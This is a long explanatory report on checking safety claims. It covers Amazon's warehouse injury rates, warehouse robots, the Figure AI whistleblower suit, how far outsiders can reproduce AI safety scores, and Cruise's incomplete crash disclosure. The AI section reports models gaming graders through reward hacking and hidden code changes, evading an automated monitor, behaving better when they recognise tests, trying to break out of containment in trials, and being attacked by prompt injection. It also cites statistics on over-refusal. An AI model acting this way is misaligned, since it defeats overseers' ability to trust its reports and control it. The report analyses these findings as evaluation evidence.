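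That calculation comes from *Failure to Deliver* (2025) by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition that campaigns against Amazon's safety record. The coalition has an interest in a high number, but its arithmetic is sound. For 2022, it and Amazon both calculated a rate of 6.9 per 100 for the company's warehouses, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Worker Injuries Dip Last Year, but Higher Than 2020* (2023) reported. The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare the rate with.

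### One year, five comparisons

The table compares Amazon's 2024 warehouse rates with five benchmarks. Three come from the coalition's analysis of the OSHA logs, and two are averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Injuries counted | Compared with | Amazon | Benchmark | Amazon's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recordable | Warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, Amazon's included | 6.2 | 5.4 | 15% higher |
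| All recordable | All warehouses, Amazon's included | 6.2 | 4.8 | 29% higher |
| All recordable | Other companies' warehouses | 6.2 | 3.7 | about two-thirds higher |
| Lost time and light duty | Other companies' warehouses | 5.9 | 3.0 | nearly double |
| Lost time only | Other companies' warehouses | 1.0 | about 1.4 | about 30% lower |

Amazon uses the benchmark in the top row. In its reply to a Senate investigation, it said the buildings in this comparison average 1,400 employees, so it makes sense to compare them with other large sites. Size does seem to matter, since injury rates in transportation and warehousing rose with the size of the site in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

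Amazon employs 79% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the average it compares itself with is largely its own rate. Even if nobody had been hurt at any other large warehouse, Amazon's rate would have been only 27% above the average (1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27). A fair test would compare Amazon with other companies' large warehouses. If Amazon's large sites had its usual warehouse rate of 6.2, the others would have to average about 2.4 to produce the official 5.4. That estimate is rough, because a small change in Amazon's rate would change it a lot.

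The bottom two rows differ because of light duty. Amazon had 4.9 light-duty cases per 100 workers, about three times the 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found almost the same gap in the 2023 data. The Nation (2024) reported the finding and pointed out that Amazon's own report highlighted lost time without addressing light duty. An Amazon representative called the reporting categories "subjective" and said that competitors report their injuries under different codes.

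Industry codes also affect the result. Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehousing code to the courier code when it filed its 2021 data, although the coalition could see no change in the work. Amazon's courier sites had a rate of 6.3 in 2023, which is below the courier average of 9.7 but above all the warehouse averages given earlier. Some of these sites may well belong under the courier code, since they prepare parcels for delivery vans. Comparing Amazon's warehouses before and after 2021 still requires counting the moved sites as warehouses throughout.

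### Fewer days off, more light duty

Amazon often cites its lost-time injury rate, which fell from 2.6 per 100 workers in 2020 to 1.2 in 2024 across its warehouses and delivery sites, according to its injury logs. Over the same years, the light-duty rate rose from 3.3 to 4.5, so the combined rate fell only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.7.

One explanation is that Amazon now gives light-duty work to injured people who would once have stayed home. That may be better for them, and a large employer has more light-duty jobs to offer, but it would lower the lost-time rate without preventing any injuries. Light-duty cases are not trivial either, since they lasted an average of 58 days in 2024.

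The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year, and each side uses one that suits its case. Amazon starts from 2019, and told the Senate committee that its US recordable rate had fallen 28% by 2023. That implies a rate of about 9 in 2019 and a fall of about a third by 2024. The coalition starts from 2020, when the rate was 6.6, and finds a fall of about 10%. The 2020 rate was probably unusually low, because Amazon had eased the pace of work in response to the pandemic. But 2020 was the latest full year when Amazon promised, in May 2021, to halve its injury rate by 2025.

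Amazon says in its newest report that the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses fell 16% in 2025, while the lost-time rate was flat. The improvement therefore came from light-duty cases and those that needed only treatment, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Applying a 16% fall to the coalition's figure for 2024 gives about 5.2 per 100. That is below the 2024 average for large warehouses (5.4), above the average for all warehouses (4.8) and far above the rate at other companies (3.7). Amazon and its critics could therefore use the same estimate to support opposite claims about whether it is safer than its industry.

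The 2024 averages were the latest available when Amazon published, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since released the 2025 averages, which a like-for-like comparison should use. Even after the fall in 2025, Amazon's overall US rate would be around 5, well above the 3.3 it promised.

### What the Senate committee found

Even careful calculations based on a company's injury logs omit injuries the company never recorded. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) examined, among other subjects, whether Amazon's logs are complete. The committee's majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation under Senator Bernie Sanders.

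The committee compared Amazon with its industry in two ways. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024) reports its finding that Amazon had 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023. Michigan Public's *Amazon manipulated injury data to make warehouses appear safer* (2024) reports that Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as those at other warehouses. Both can be true because Amazon's own injuries raise the industry average.

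The more serious charge, reported in O'Donovan and Gurley's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, was that the company manipulated its data and discouraged injured workers from seeking outside care. Treatment beyond first aid makes an injury recordable, so an injury may never appear in the log if an on-site clinic sends the worker back to the line with an ice pack. The committee also found that Amazon keeps an internal injury rate well above the one it reports. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the internal count includes bruises and small cuts, which the law doesn't require Amazon to report and which are good practice to track. But the committee's staff said the count also included concussions that Amazon should have reported, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024).

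Amazon denies under-reporting injuries. It says that its clinics give only first aid, that employees can see an outside doctor at any time, and that a six-month OSHA investigation found "no intentional, willful, or systemic errors" in its records. Its injury logs give the denial some support, because a company trying to hide injuries would be unlikely to record light-duty cases at three times the rate of its competitors. Part of that gap may exist because other warehouses record less. Federal prosecutors in New York were still investigating worker safety at Amazon in mid-2024, and the Senate HELP Committee had earlier said the inquiry covered possible misrepresentation.

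The committee also cited two internal studies. In 2020, the Project Soteria team found that two temporary pandemic policies, more time off and a pause in disciplining people who worked too slowly, both lowered the risk of injury. The team asked Amazon to keep them, but company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. In 2021, Project Elderwand estimated that people who pick items from shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, before their risk of lower-back injury increased. Silicon UK reports that Amazon did not adopt rules to keep workers under that limit.

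Amazon replied that its economists had found Soteria's methods flawed and that a trial of forced breaks under Elderwand had not worked. It also pointed to a Washington state case in which a judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and ruled that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal. It weakens the committee's case but does not establish that the pace was safe. If Soteria was wrong, Amazon could have published it with its economists' objections and let readers judge.

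Some states now require warehouses to give workers such information directly. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that New York's labour department opened an investigation in November 2026 into Amazon's JFK8 warehouse, where about 6,000 people work. Workers complained that Amazon had withheld written quotas and evaluations of ergonomic risks. Amazon says it complies with the law and doesn't use fixed quotas.

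### Robots and two kinds of injury

None of these company-wide rates isolates the effect of robots. Amazon has written that it expected mobile robots to make its warehouses safer and that "we were right", citing a general decline in injuries and anecdotes from staff. Testing the claim requires separating sites with robots from sites without them, but OSHA's forms don't record which sites have robots.

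In a study published in the journal *ILR Review* in April 2025, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with those at its conventional ones. Their data included records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

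George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) lists broken bones and traumatic falls among severe injuries. Robots that carry shelves to workers save them much of the walking and heavy lifting, but the workers then stand in one place and repeat the same movements faster, which leads to strains. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase in these injuries. In unverified online comments, some workers described picking targets two or three times those at conventional sites.

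If a conventional warehouse had 2 severe and 6 non-severe injuries a year, the study's percentages imply that a robotic one would have 1.2 and 10.6. Amazon could truthfully report 40% fewer severe injuries in robotic warehouses, and a union could report 77% more non-severe ones. Total injuries would be 48% higher, at 11.8 instead of 8. The total would be lower only if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of injuries in the conventional warehouse. The total isn't obviously the right measure either, since it counts a crushed foot and a sore wrist equally.

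An earlier union analysis seems to contradict the study, but both could be right because they classify injuries differently. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's finding that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate over 54% higher than at its other sites. The coalition counts every lost-time and light-duty case as serious, including a strained wrist that puts someone on easier work, which the study could count as non-severe.

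Amazon didn't assign robots to warehouses at random, and sites with robots may differ in other ways, such as how much they ship, so the robots may not account for all of the difference the study found. The data also predate newer robots such as Proteus, which moves carts among people instead of in a fenced area. Amazon could easily update the comparison, because it knows which robots each site has. When asked about robots in October 2026, it cited its global injury rates, which combine all its sites.

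### The Figure AI lawsuit

Figure AI makes humanoid robots meant to work where people do. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, two months after investors valued it at $39 billion. He says Figure fired him in September, days after he made what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints". According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he had warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

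The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. For readers of safety documents, its most important allegation concerns a detailed safety roadmap that Figure showed to prospective investors. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* reports Gruendel's claim that the company weakened the roadmap after a major funding round. A safety plan that was accurate when investors read it can become misleading within a month, and people outside the company would have no way to notice.

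Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and has promised to contest the suit, according to AllMind AI. The complaint is one side's account, and a fired employee has reasons to present events unfavourably. Gruendel asked for a jury trial. If the case gets that far, the roadmap and its later versions could become evidence that outsiders can read, but a settlement could keep them private.

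### What an outsider could check about a humanoid

Injury logs provide little information about humanoids so far. If a humanoid hurts a warehouse employee, the employer has to log the injury, but the yearly summary doesn't name the robot or its maker. This applies to any robot that Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics or Tesla puts into a workplace. The Norwegian-American company 1X wants its robots to work in homes, where there is no employer to log injuries.

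A small workforce can also go a year without a lost-time injury by chance. Ordinary warehouses outside Amazon have about 1.4 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. At that rate, 100 people working full time beside a company's humanoids would have about a one in four chance of a year without one. The company could announce this as a perfect record, but it would be almost no evidence that the humanoids are safe.

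At this stage, force tests would be more informative. They would measure how hard and how fast a moving arm hits a dummy head, and how often the robot stops in time. ISO, the international standards body, revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Its 2016 specification for robots that share space with workers, ISO/TS 15066, lists force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. If a maker published its measurements beside those limits, readers could judge a claim like Gruendel's for themselves.

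Those documents, however, are poorly suited to walking robots. Cutting the power makes a robot arm on a bench safe, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Until a standard defines a safe stop for these robots, a maker can report that its emergency stop works in 996 of 1,000 trials without disclosing where the robot fell.

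## Whether outsiders can reproduce an AI developer's safety scores

Outsiders can seldom reproduce an AI model's published safety score exactly. They usually lack part of the test, and a small change in how someone runs it can move the result by more than the difference between two models. An AI model is still easier to test than a robot, because anyone with an account can send it questions, while checking a robot maker's force measurements requires a robot and a laboratory.

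### What it takes to repeat one score

In May 2025, OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub included StrongReject, an academic collection of common jailbreaks. OpenAI's models scored between 0.23 and 0.85 on it, where 1 is perfect, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'*. To reproduce one of these scores, an outsider needs the prompts, the grader that marks the answers, the run settings, the exact model version, and a list of the safeguards that were on.

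Anthropic has a similar site, the Transparency Hub. The table compares what OpenAI published on its hub in May 2025 with what Anthropic (2026) published in October.

| Needed | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Public for StrongReject and a factual quiz, SimpleQA; described but not published for its own refusal tests | Public for a test of political even-handedness and a few others; mostly described by subject and number |
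| Grader | An automated tool that applies OpenAI's policies | Often another Claude model |
| Settings | The rule for combining jailbreak attempts, but not the number of runs | Often the number of runs, such as 10 for each harmful coding request |
| Model version | Dated versions of some models | The model's name |
| Safeguards | Web browsing off in the factual tests | Extra product safeguards off in most tests of agents |

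The main obstacle to reproducing a developer's safety scores is that companies keep the test prompts private. They have a good reason to, because a model that has seen the prompts in training may do well on them and badly on others. As a compromise, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues published 500 of the 1,010 prompts in *FORTRESS*, a benchmark of requests that threaten public safety. Anyone can run the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half has probably trained on it.

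Some of OpenAI's system cards describe tests that an outsider could largely rebuild. For the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI used its moderation tool to select the 200 most toxic conversations in each category from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used recent conversations with its own users, stripped of identifying details, to estimate how often the model would misbehave. This test is more realistic, but privacy rules prevent anyone else from running it.

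The version tested matters because companies change models without changing their names. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of one GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, and the share of answers with made-up facts rose from 49% to 52%. If OpenAI used all 4,000 or so questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points, so the change was probably real. An outsider who tested the October version and compared the result with the August figure would have found a discrepancy even though nobody had made a mistake.

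Sometimes the developer doesn't test the released version either. OpenAI tested near-final versions of its o1 model for dangerous capabilities. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said the later changes were too minor to require new tests, but conceded that OpenAI had missed a chance to explain the difference, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*.

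Differences in safeguards also cause mismatched results. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside cybersecurity tests are run with safeguards deliberately lowered, to measure what a model can do rather than how the public version behaves. Someone using the same prompts with an ordinary account would get a more reassuring result.

### How scoring choices move a result

Suppose a model resists 18 of 20 jailbreak techniques tried on one harmful request. Its average score is 90%. On the hub, however, OpenAI's StrongReject score counted only the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt. Here those are the two that worked, so the model scores zero.

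For GPT-5.1, OpenAI adapted StrongReject by inserting known jailbreaks into its own prompts and reporting the share of safe answers. A reader who saw 0.5 for an old model on the hub and 0.9 for a new one in a card might think the new model was much safer, when most of the difference could come from the change in scoring.

The worst-10% rule may also explain part of the gap between the hub's two jailbreak tests, because OpenAI describes this harsher scoring only for StrongReject. OpenAI's models scored between 0.90 and 1.00 against jailbreaks written by people, and eWeek concluded that they were robust against manual attacks but susceptible to automated ones.

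The number of attempts matters as much. Anthropic tests prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, in 7.1% of cases when they had 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.5%, since

1 − (1 − 0.0049)¹⁵ = 0.071.

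If the first attack always succeeds in some scenarios and no attack ever succeeds in the rest, the success rate is 7.1% for one attempt as well as for 15. The same model could therefore score anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1% if the company allowed one attempt instead of 15. Anthropic reports results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so readers can choose the one closest to the attacker they are worried about.

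Standing instructions can even reverse a comparison between two models. Anthropic measured how often its models acknowledge other points of view on political subjects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than its predecessor through the API, the service developers build on (41.4% against 45.7%), but more often on Anthropic's own site (60.2% against 52.9%), where the company instructs the model to engage with different viewpoints. Anthropic avoided selective disclosure by publishing both results.

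The refusal rate is the easiest score to inflate. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" refuses 100% of harmful requests but is useless. OpenAI therefore also tests whether models answer harmless requests. When its safety evaluations hub launched, most models scored about 0.99 for declining harmful prompts, but none scored above 0.80 for answering harmless ones.

Knight and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version of it. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a low risk score of 14 out of 100, but the model refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.06% of them but had a risk score of 78. These models are old, but their results show why neither the risk score nor the refusal rate on harmless prompts is informative alone.

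As a coding agent, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of permitted security work, up from 88.7%. More caution would have raised the first figure but lowered the second, so the model must have become better at telling harmful requests from permitted ones, at least on the 122 requests in this test.

Factual tests involve a similar choice about how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong, because it declined fewer questions. For example, an old model might get 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and a new one 46 right and 22 wrong. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the new model scores higher, 24 to 20. If each cancels four, as it might in medicine, the old model scores higher, −40 to −42.

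### The two hubs since 2025

OpenAI promised to update its hub periodically and did so at least once. The original version included tests of refusals, jailbreaks, factual accuracy and whether a model obeys the right instruction when two conflict. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an outsider's tutorial that was online by February 2026, also lists a newer refusal test based on long conversations and a revised version of SimpleQA.

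OpenAI's dashboard still included the old refusal test, even though the company's system card for GPT-5 had already explained that recent models score almost perfectly on it, so it no longer gives a useful signal of small changes. The dashboard's many scores of 0.99 look impressive but can't show whether the next model is safer.

In October 2025, OpenAI still named the hub among its safety measures in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*. By August 2026, its main safety page directed readers to a "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages. In November, the front page of that newer site, *Deployment safety*, listed system cards and their updates.

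On the original hub, readers could pick several models and see their scores on the same test side by side. With a list of separate cards, they must collect the scores themselves, and OpenAI has warned that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

ConductAtlas also recorded that several older system cards disappeared from OpenAI's safety page between August 19 and September 5, probably because OpenAI had added a "Load more" button to the list.

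When Anthropic launched its hub, it wrote that the first regular report covered banned accounts, appeals, reports of child abuse material and government requests for data. By June 2025, Anthropic had added summaries of test results for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025), and by October 2026 the hub had a summary for each recent model.

In those summaries, Anthropic features tests on political even-handedness and honesty for Sonnet 5.5, and tests on elections and the safety of agents for Haiku 5.5. A reader who relies on the hub can't find out whether Haiku 5.5 is as honest as Sonnet 5.5, or whether Anthropic picked each model's best subjects. The choice may reflect how people use each model, and the summaries refer readers to the full cards.

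Some of Anthropic's choices make its own models look worse by comparison. Its chart of prompt injection results compares its models with those of other developers, but three Chinese models in the chart did not take the tests in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. In those tests, attacks on Haiku 5.5 succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% in tests with other tools and 0.2% in coding tests. Leaving out the screen-based tests probably makes the Chinese models look safer than a full test would.

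### When companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. The team looked for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. They used simulated settings and disabled some safeguards outside the model.

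None of the models tested appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while the company's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to cooperate with misuse.

In their joint evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own tests on the other's models. This did not reproduce any published score, but it did check whether a developer's models hold up on tests it did not design. Such checks are useful because a company tends to train its models against the failures it already measures. For the same reason, each company's own models have an advantage on its tests. Chronist's *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation*, an unofficial summary, reports that OpenAI found its own o3 and o4-mini relatively robust to jailbreaks and Claude weaker when attackers rephrased a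 harmful request in the past tense. But OpenAI also found Claude strong at following the right instruction when two conflicted.

Chronist adds that some of the differences came from errors by the automated grader, so people had to read the answers. Such errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 30 unsafe answers in 1,000. If the grader misses a fifth of them and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones, it reports 24 real failures and 29 false ones. The published score would be 94.7% safe instead of 97%, and more than half of the recorded failures would be the grader's mistakes.

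The results were also outdated by the time they appeared, because OpenAI (2025) had replaced the models with GPT-5, which it described as substantially better at avoiding flattery and made-up facts.

### One test for every developer

Developers choose their own tests, so two companies' reports rarely include the same one. Of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models by March 2024, according to a count cited in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024).

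Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026 to put many developers' models through the same 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model games the scorer instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
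| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The benchmark has only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan must have run them repeatedly, since one run of each could only give multiples of 4%, but repetition doesn't show how a model would behave in other scenarios. If a model always does the same thing in a given scenario, a score of 62.8% could be off by about 19 points in either direction. The gap between OpenAI and Google is far too large to be due to the choice of scenarios, but different scenarios could easily change the order of Grok and Gemini.

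The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google had the worst of these results on reward hacking, but two of its other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted prompt injection best. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. If Google had chosen which results to publish, it could truthfully have reported only those on prompt injection.

Gray Swan says that it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and also has models in the ranking, which is a conflict of interest. The results give no sign that Gray Swan favored Nvidia, since attacks on its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, the worst result on prompt injection. A more likely bias is towards making all models look vulnerable, because a security company benefits when customers learn that models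 are easy to attack. That would affect the models' scores more than their ranking.

The tracker also gives a rough check on one of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5.5 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes. That rate would be lower than either Gemini model's, but Anthropic's models ranked just behind both on the tracker. Gray Swan may have used newer attacks or different settings, or it may not have tested Opus 5.5 on this hazard. Explaining the discrepancy would require the same five pieces of information as before.

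Government institutes could provide a more authoritative second score, but only if they identify what they tested. In 2024 the UK institute published results for five models without naming them, as Stanford CRFM pointed out, so nobody could compare them with the developers' figures. The benchmark that the institutes built with Gray Swan avoids that problem, but readers still depend on Anthropic's account for the Claude scores on the benchmark's hub.

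### When a model recognises a test

Repeating a safety test doesn't show how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Test prompts often look artificial because they may describe a company that doesn't exist or offer an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. A model that has learned to spot such signs may be more careful when it sees them, even if nobody trained it to.

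Suppose a model recognises 60% of the prompts in a refusal test and refuses 99% of those. It refuses only 80% of the harmful requests that it takes to be real. Its score is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 91.4%.

In actual use, where nothing looks like a test, the model's refusal rate is 80%. The developer has reported its 91.4% score honestly, and an outsider with the same prompts, grader and settings would get 91.4% too. But the score overstates how often the model refuses in actual use. This gap grows as models get better at recognising tests, so scores can rise while the refusal rate in actual use stays constant.

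Prompts from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests, which is an argument for OpenAI's private test on user traffic. Anthropic's November warning about single-prompt tests is also an argument for more realistic testing. But using private conversations to make a test more realistic also makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce.

Tests can also miss failures that take longer to appear than the test allows. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model that it trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of employees. They saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures. Outsiders who repeated the original tests would have got the same results and missed the failures too.

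### What admissions are worth

OpenAI's post is a fairly strong sign of candour because it gives readers reason to doubt the company's other published scores. If the tests missed one kind of failure, they may have missed others.

Anthropic made a comparable admission in its August 2026 risk report, raising its estimate of the risk that its models behave in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". It cited recently disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It also wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

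Raising the rating anyway was a cautious choice, but it is weak evidence that the company cared about more than its image, because the incidents were already public and keeping the old rating would have been embarrassing too. The reasoning is also hard to test. If a company can keep its arguments and change its conclusion, readers can't tell what evidence would move the rating to "moderate".

The Next Web's headline refers to a more telling admission, that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for 133 million conversations with contractors. Outsiders would have had trouble finding this out, so the company probably could have kept quiet. In general, an admission is better evidence of candour when nobody else was likely to reveal the fact, when it is specific enough to be wrong, and when it hurts the company's product.

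One figure on Anthropic's hub also does well by that standard. The company tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 as its leading model, and businesses use it as an agent in this way. But the figure appears in the summary for Haiku 5.5, where it makes the smaller model's 6% look good by comparison.

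### What nobody outside can test

Outsiders cannot reproduce a developer's safety scores without access to the model, even if they have all the prompts and settings. For example, they cannot run GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI is holding it back until it meets the company's safety standards, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). They also cannot repeat the trials described there, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models regularly try to break out of the systems that contain them.

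Training is equally closed to outsiders. Anthropic reports that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. Anthropic then gave models the records of these sessions and asked for a summary, and Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. That is a good result, but only Anthropic could run the test because it starts from records of its own training. Outsiders also can't confirm that a developer kept the test questions out of the training data.

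The last gap is tests that a company ran but didn't report, because re-running a test can check only a published score. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has promised four outside evaluators access to training and evaluation data. That access could let them see results the company didn't publish.

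## Incidents: who made them public, and how long it took

Outsiders can't repeat an accident the way they can repeat a test, so what the public learns about one depends on who holds the record and whether they disclose it. Unusually full records exist for two vehicle cases, one involving the robotaxi company Cruise and the other Tesla, because lawyers obtained internal messages and crash data.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

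The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The firm was working for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. Its lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise later explained that it did this because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

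The first news stories blamed Cruise alone, partly because the fire department's statement left out the Nissan. Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Executives tried to correct the story, and at 12:53 a.m. the company posted a statement that didn't mention the dragging, which its writers did not yet know about.

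| October 3 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, finishes uploading, but no alert goes out until 6:28 |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director tells an internal channel with 77 members that the car moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the public statement as it is |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief NHTSA; the video keeps cutting out, and nobody mentions the dragging |
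| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its federal crash report, which leaves out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials see the video play properly, ask whether the car moved with the woman underneath, and hear that it did |

Cruise gave reporters much less information. Well into that afternoon, its staff showed them a slowed-down version of the short video and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. Several outlets, including CNBC and ABC News, published that account. Showing only the first part of the video was selective disclosure. The claim about the complete stop was false, and senior communications staff knew enough after the morning meetings to correct it. The head of communications argued that Cruise had told its regulators and had "no obligation to share anything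 with the press". Cruise kept the claim in its talking points until October 13.

On October 5 a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about the dragging, which he had heard about from Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Cruise decided not to respond. The next day Forbes published what was apparently the first public report of the dragging. Peskin may have heard about it from the city officials who had watched the video on October 3.

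### Why Cruise's reports left it out

Cruise's staff expected NHTSA to ask about the dragging and drafted an answer. According to notes from their preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". But they planned to play the video and wait for questions. When the presenter's home internet connection failed, nobody described the part of the video that NHTSA had missed. Officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), some of whom had looked away in shock, also left their briefing that day without understanding that the car had dragged the woman.

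Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the agency's Standing General Order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report. Cruise's rules required the deputy general counsel to approve it, and nobody brought up the dragging. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, received a reply about the woman's medical condition, and told NHTSA there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have reviewed that filing. The 30-day report included the dragging, after General Motors urged a closer look.

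Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video, which showed the dragging, an hour before filing the first report. That supports Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm instead blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But outsiders who use the federal crash database, as IIHS did, see the written account, not the video.

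NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of the car's behavior and partly because on October 3 Cruise had not disclosed the pullover. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise's chief executive described the dragging in a blog post the same morning, 21 days after senior leaders had discussed it.

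### What the omission cost

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and made it submit a plan for complying with the reporting order. Cruise also had to tell the agency how many vehicles it was running and how far they had travelled, information that NHTSA has declined to require from every operator. When Cruise rechecked its earlier reports, it found four others that needed more detail about what the driving system had done, according to NHTSA's order.

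In November 2024 Cruise also settled a criminal charge. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a deferred prosecution agreement that lets prosecutors bring the case if the company breaks the terms within three years. Cruise paid $500,000. The state utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three penalties total about $2.1 million.

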